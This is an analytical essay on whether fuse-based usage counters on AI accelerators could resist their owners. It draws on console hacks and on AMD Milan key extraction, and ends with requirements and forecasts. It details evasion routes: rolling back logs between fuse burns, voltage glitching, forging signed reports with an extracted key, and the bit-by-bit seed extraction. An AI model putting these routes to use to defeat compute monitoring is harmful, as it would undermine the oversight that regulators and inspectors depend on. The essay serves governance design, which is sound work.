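Michael Steil of the Free60 project argued at a hacker congress in 2007 that any popular locked-down system eventually gets hacked. His article *Playstation 3 Hacking* lists thirteen devices. The time to the first hack is known for twelve of them, and eleven of those were hacked within a year.

The exception was Sony's PlayStation 3, which lasted three and a half to four years. Steil attributes this to Sony letting owners install Linux, which removed the main reason to attack. Sony dropped the feature from new consoles in September 2009, and a hacker broke into the hypervisor four months later. Some readers disputed this explanation, saying that most hackers wanted pirated games. The list also counts any hack that ran unauthorised programs, many of which would not have defeated a fuse counter.

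A late break can do more damage to usage logs than to consoles. By the time hackers broke the Xbox One, Microsoft had already sold most of the games it was protecting. But if the owner of an accelerator holds the only copy of its log, a flaw found in year six lets them rewrite entries from year one. An inspector can prevent this by collecting copies periodically, so that a later attack puts only the entries since the last collection at risk.

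### Second reading: good design outlasts the product

Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and found that sound design and careful implementation could have prevented most of them, including most modchips. They count glitching as an attack on the board because the attacker manipulates the chip's inputs without altering the chip.

In the first Xbox, Microsoft sent a decryption key unencrypted from one chip to another, assuming that amateurs could not record such fast signals. It also switched ciphers late in development without noticing that this made an integrity check useless. Its fix used a weak hash function, and hackers soon found a way to alter the program without changing the hash.

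The Xbox 360's disc drive went through a longer series of repairs. The processor could not tell a genuine disc from a copy, so it had to trust the drive:

1. One early drive kept its secret key unencrypted in a separate memory chip.
2. A later model gave out its key through a serial port if its owner opened it halfway with the power off and then restored the power. Its successor gave out the key through a different port.
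3. On the next model, owners lowered the supply voltage until the drive misread its memory as blank and entered a factory mode.
4. Microsoft then tied the memory's write-protection pin to ground inside the chip's package. Owners drilled into the package and cut the wire.
5. The last model neither revealed its key nor accepted replacement firmware. Microsoft paired it with a processor that resisted the reset glitch.

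Harrison and colleagues write that the final Xbox 360 hardware is widely considered secure against physical attack. They also found no modchips for the Xbox One. The 2026 attack has since broken only the earliest version of that console.

The Switch 2's boot ROM also remains unbroken so far, even though, according to TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026), Nintendo had sold 17.37 million of the consoles by the end of 2025.

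Microsoft needed many attempts to get the drive right, and hackers exposed its mistakes. The first accelerator with a log counter would probably have mistakes too, and its maker might learn of them only if whoever found them chose to report them.

### Third reading: consoles are a poor guide

Millions of owners can attack a console, many of them share what they learn, and the console has to detect any problem without outside help. An accelerator's log would have far fewer potential attackers, and an inspector could remember its past reports, refuse suspicious ones and visit the data centre.

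Today's accelerators also don't show whether log counters would withstand determined owners, because nobody designed them to keep secure usage logs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even NVIDIA's H100 has no built-in sealed log.

This reading is right that the cases differ, but some of the differences help the owner and others help the inspector.

### How much an owner could rewind between burns

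Suppose a chip has 64 fuses for its log and has to last five years. It can burn one fuse every:

5 × 365 / 64 = 28.5 days

At one entry per minute, the log grows to 5 × 365 × 1,440 = 2,628,000 entries, or about 41,000 per fuse.

An owner could copy the log just after a burn, run a hidden job for four weeks, and restore the copy before the next burn. The fuse count would not have changed, so the old log would still match it and the chip would appear to have been idle.

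A poor choice of trigger would make this worse. Suppose the chip burns a fuse after every 41,000 entries and stores its count towards the next burn with the log. Restoring an old copy of the log then also restores the old count. An owner who rewinds after 40,000 entries never reaches the next burn and can hide five years of work without using a fuse. The chip therefore has to keep the count somewhere the owner can't rewind it.

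| What fixes the history in place | Interval | Entries an owner could rewind |
|---|---|---|
| 64 fuses | 28.5 days | About 41,000 |
| 1,024 fuses | 1.8 days | About 2,570 |
| Daily report to an inspector | 1 day | 1,440 |
| Hourly report to an inspector | 1 hour | 60 |

Regular reports take fewer resources than fuses to shorten the interval, because the inspector only has to store the number and hash of the newest entry. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites several systems that protect cloud services from rollback, including ROTE and Nimble, which rely on other machines to store the latest state. An owner can disconnect the chip, so the inspector would have to treat a missing report as suspicious.

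### Why fewer restarts help the owner

The effect of a glitch usually lasts until the next restart. Suppose a glitch takes 30 minutes on average to succeed, the longest time reported for the Xbox One attack. Someone who turns on a console every day would spend 182 hours a year waiting. For an accelerator that restarts every three months, the wait would be two hours a year, or 0.02% of the time. Its owner could also remove the glitching equipment after each success, leaving little for an inspector to find.

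An inspector could demand daily restarts. For a single chip this would cost the owner about 2% of its time. A large job would lose more, because it can't begin until the glitch has worked on every chip. If 1,000 chips each have their own glitching equipment and each takes 30 minutes on average, the expected wait for the slowest is:

30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 225 minutes

That is about 16% of each day. The restarts would slow a hidden job without preventing it, and honest users would lose time to them too.

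Failed starts could be more revealing, since finding the right settings for the Xbox One attack took at least 100,000 of them. A circuit that counted starts before any software ran would record such a search, unless the owner ran it on a spare chip the inspector did not know about.

### What the owner stands to gain

An accelerator's owner has far more at stake than the $600 that Microsoft planned for with the Xbox One. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million of them went to China illegally within a few weeks. An owner with $2.5 billion of servers could spend $10 million developing an attack and add only 0.4% to its costs.

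Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides potential attackers into three tiers:

- **Commercial companies** would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks.
- **Well-resourced groups that are not states** could also glitch chips or measure their power use to find keys.
- **States** could open chips and edit their circuits, or insert a backdoor during design or manufacture.

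Ansari considers it economically implausible to open thousands of chips one by one. A backdoor is the greater danger because a single change would affect an entire production run.

Ansari therefore argues that a chip does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as circumvention costs companies and other private groups more than compliance, and an attack by a state leaves evidence that an inspector can find. Nuclear inspections work in a similar way, since a country can break the rules but has difficulty doing so unnoticed. A log counter can realistically meet this standard only if someone looks for evidence of tampering.

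### What a distant inspector can and cannot tell

In remote attestation, as *BOLT* (2025) describes it, an AI chip's maker holds the public key that matches the chip's private key, so an inspector can verify the chip's signed reports from a distance.

An inspector who reads a chip's counter regularly can compare each count with an outside record of the previous one, which consoles don't have. If the last report gave a count of 5,000, a new report of 4,200 is evidence of tampering, even if a glitch has caused the chip to accept 4,200 as correct.

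But a signature shows only that someone had the key. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests ways to measure a chip's activity without relying on secret hardware. One fills the chip's memory, and another gives it calculations that must run in sequence. Suppose an inspector asks a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory to fill 70 of them with data based on a fresh random number and return a result within seconds. A large hidden job would not fit in the remaining 10. The owner could still pause the job or use another chip to answer, so the inspector would have to test many chips at once and at unpredictable times.

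### What an inspector would find in the data centre

Ansari rates physical inspection as possible with today's technology, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Inspectors can also be fooled. According to the same indictment, the defendants set up thousands of non-working copies of servers to pass an audit by the manufacturer. They allegedly later prepared some of the copies for a US government inspection, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. The charges are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

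EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes other such prosecutions. It reports relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

An inspector should ask chips to sign a random challenge instead of reading their labels, because an empty server can't sign one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates secure chip identities as highly feasible within one to three years and warns that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined adversary.

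Inspectors would not have to open every server. Suppose an owner has attached glitching equipment to 1% of 10,000 chips. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This works only if the equipment is still there and the inspector can recognise it. A software-only attack leaves nothing for the inspector to see.

Electricity use is a useful cross-check on the log. If 1,000 accelerators draw 700 watts each for 28.5 days, they use about 479,000 kilowatt-hours, which would contradict a log that shows them idle. Ansari notes that power data can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

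*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the attacks on server memory are harder to carry out in well-guarded data centres, because the attacker has to install a device inside the machine. This security protects customers from outsiders, but when the owner is the attacker, it keeps others from discovering the attack.

### A forged log from no real chip

The best evidence on key extraction comes from AMD's Epyc Milan processors. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which these chips derive their attestation keys.

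Milan does not stop its owner from starting an old bootloader. AMD relies on a chain of keys instead. The fuses hold a root seed, s₂₅₅, and the chip computes each lower seed by hashing the one above it:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Version 3 firmware receives a key derived from s₃. It can compute s₂, but it can't reverse the hash to obtain s₄, so an owner who breaks version 3 can't pose as version 4. Anyone who knows s₂₅₅ can pose as any version.

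Shen and Qin first took control of an old bootloader, through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021. That gave them only the oldest keys. The boot ROM had also blocked the fuses holding the root seed from being read. But it had not blocked further burning, and this was enough to reveal the seed:

1. The attacker burns one bit of the seed and restarts the processor.
2. If the processor's attestation key has changed, the bit was 0. If the key is the same, the bit was already 1.
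3. The attacker repeats this for all 256 bits.

At five minutes per restart, this would take about 21 hours. Afterwards every bit of the seed is 1, so the chip can no longer derive its original keys, but the attacker can compute them on any computer.

AMD had designed an error check for these fuses that could have detected the changes, but had not turned it on. Shen and Qin recommend enforcing that check and blocking further writes to the seed. They found a second method, which used other unprotected fuses to make the chip accept their own firmware as version 255.

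An owner who extracted an accelerator's signing key could run hidden jobs on the chip while a laptop used the key to answer the inspector's challenges. The laptop could report any count and any history. Sending a fresh nonce would not reveal the substitution, because the laptop would sign it correctly.

Extracting a key is less useful to an owner if it destroys the chip. If every chip has its own key, the owner learns only the key of a chip that no longer works. The owner could use that key to falsify the chip's past usage in remote reports, but this wouldn't work if the inspector asked to see the chip. Secrets shared between chips are more dangerous. All Milan processors contain the same boot ROM key, so extracting it from one helps an attacker with all the others.

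### What would block each route

| Route | What it would do to a log counter | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Run code before the check | The chip works while the log and the counter stand still | A separate circuit counts the work, whichever firmware is running |
| Corrupt the check | The chip accepts an old log as current | The inspector repeats the comparison with their own record of the last count |
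| Corrupt the fuse reading | The chip signs a count that is too low | The chip reads two mirrored copies of the fuses before each report, and the inspector rejects any count that has fallen |
| Prevent the burn | The log grows while the counter stands still | The chip raises the counter and reads it back before releasing a key that the job needs |
| Replace the storage or the chip | An old log returns with its old counter, or a clean chip takes over | The counter is on the accelerator's own chip, and the inspector has a list of all the chips' public keys |
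| Extract the device key | The owner can sign any history without the chip | Every chip has its own key, in fuses protected against both reading and writing, and inspectors test chips in person |

The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Ansari finds that counting computation on the chip still needs research and development.

It is also hard to rule out that an owner could block the burn. Petrie notes that a maker can write fixed data into antifuses in a trusted facility, out of the owner's reach. But a log counter has to keep burning fuses after the sale, using power that the owner supplies.

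Harrison and colleagues suggest that the chip sign only in response to a fresh request signed by the inspector. This would help protect the key, because some attacks work out a key by measuring a chip's power use during many thousands of signatures. An owner who could not produce signatures at will would have far fewer measurements to work with.

### Forecasts for three kinds of owner

The percentages below are the author's inference from this record. Each is the chance that an owner who seriously tries could hide a month of work on their own chips within four years of the chips' release. The second and third columns assume the maker has tried to meet all six requirements.

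| Owner | Counter added to today's chips by a firmware update | New chip with remote checks only | New chip with remote checks and unannounced inspections | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with $10,000 | 50% | 10% | 5% | Medium |
| Company with $10 million | 85% | 40% | 15% | Medium for today's chips, low for new ones |
| State | 95% | 70% | 30% | High for today's chips, low for new ones |

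**A hobbyist** would depend mainly on other people's published exploits. The 50% figure matches the share of older devices in the first table that were hacked within four years. The estimate for a new chip is much lower because the inspector's records would defeat simple rollbacks and few hobbyists can afford to ruin accelerators while practising.

**A company** could pay specialists to work on an attack for several years, and one newcomer to glitching broke the Xbox One in about two. Attacking today's chips might take less time, since the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and the Milan attack needed none. Inspections change this estimate most, because the company would have to hide the equipment and the electricity use, and keep every employee involved from reporting it.

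**A state** could add a backdoor during manufacture or keep inspectors away from some of its chips. The 30% estimate is the least certain, because it depends on how much access the state grants.

Distrust could also defeat the system even if no attack succeeds. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may stop relying on chip monitoring if they think a rival could have subverted it. They might then demand to see every job or to have inspectors confirm that the chips are switched off. A 30% chance of undetected cheating may be low enough for a regulator checking on companies, but rival states could well find it too high.
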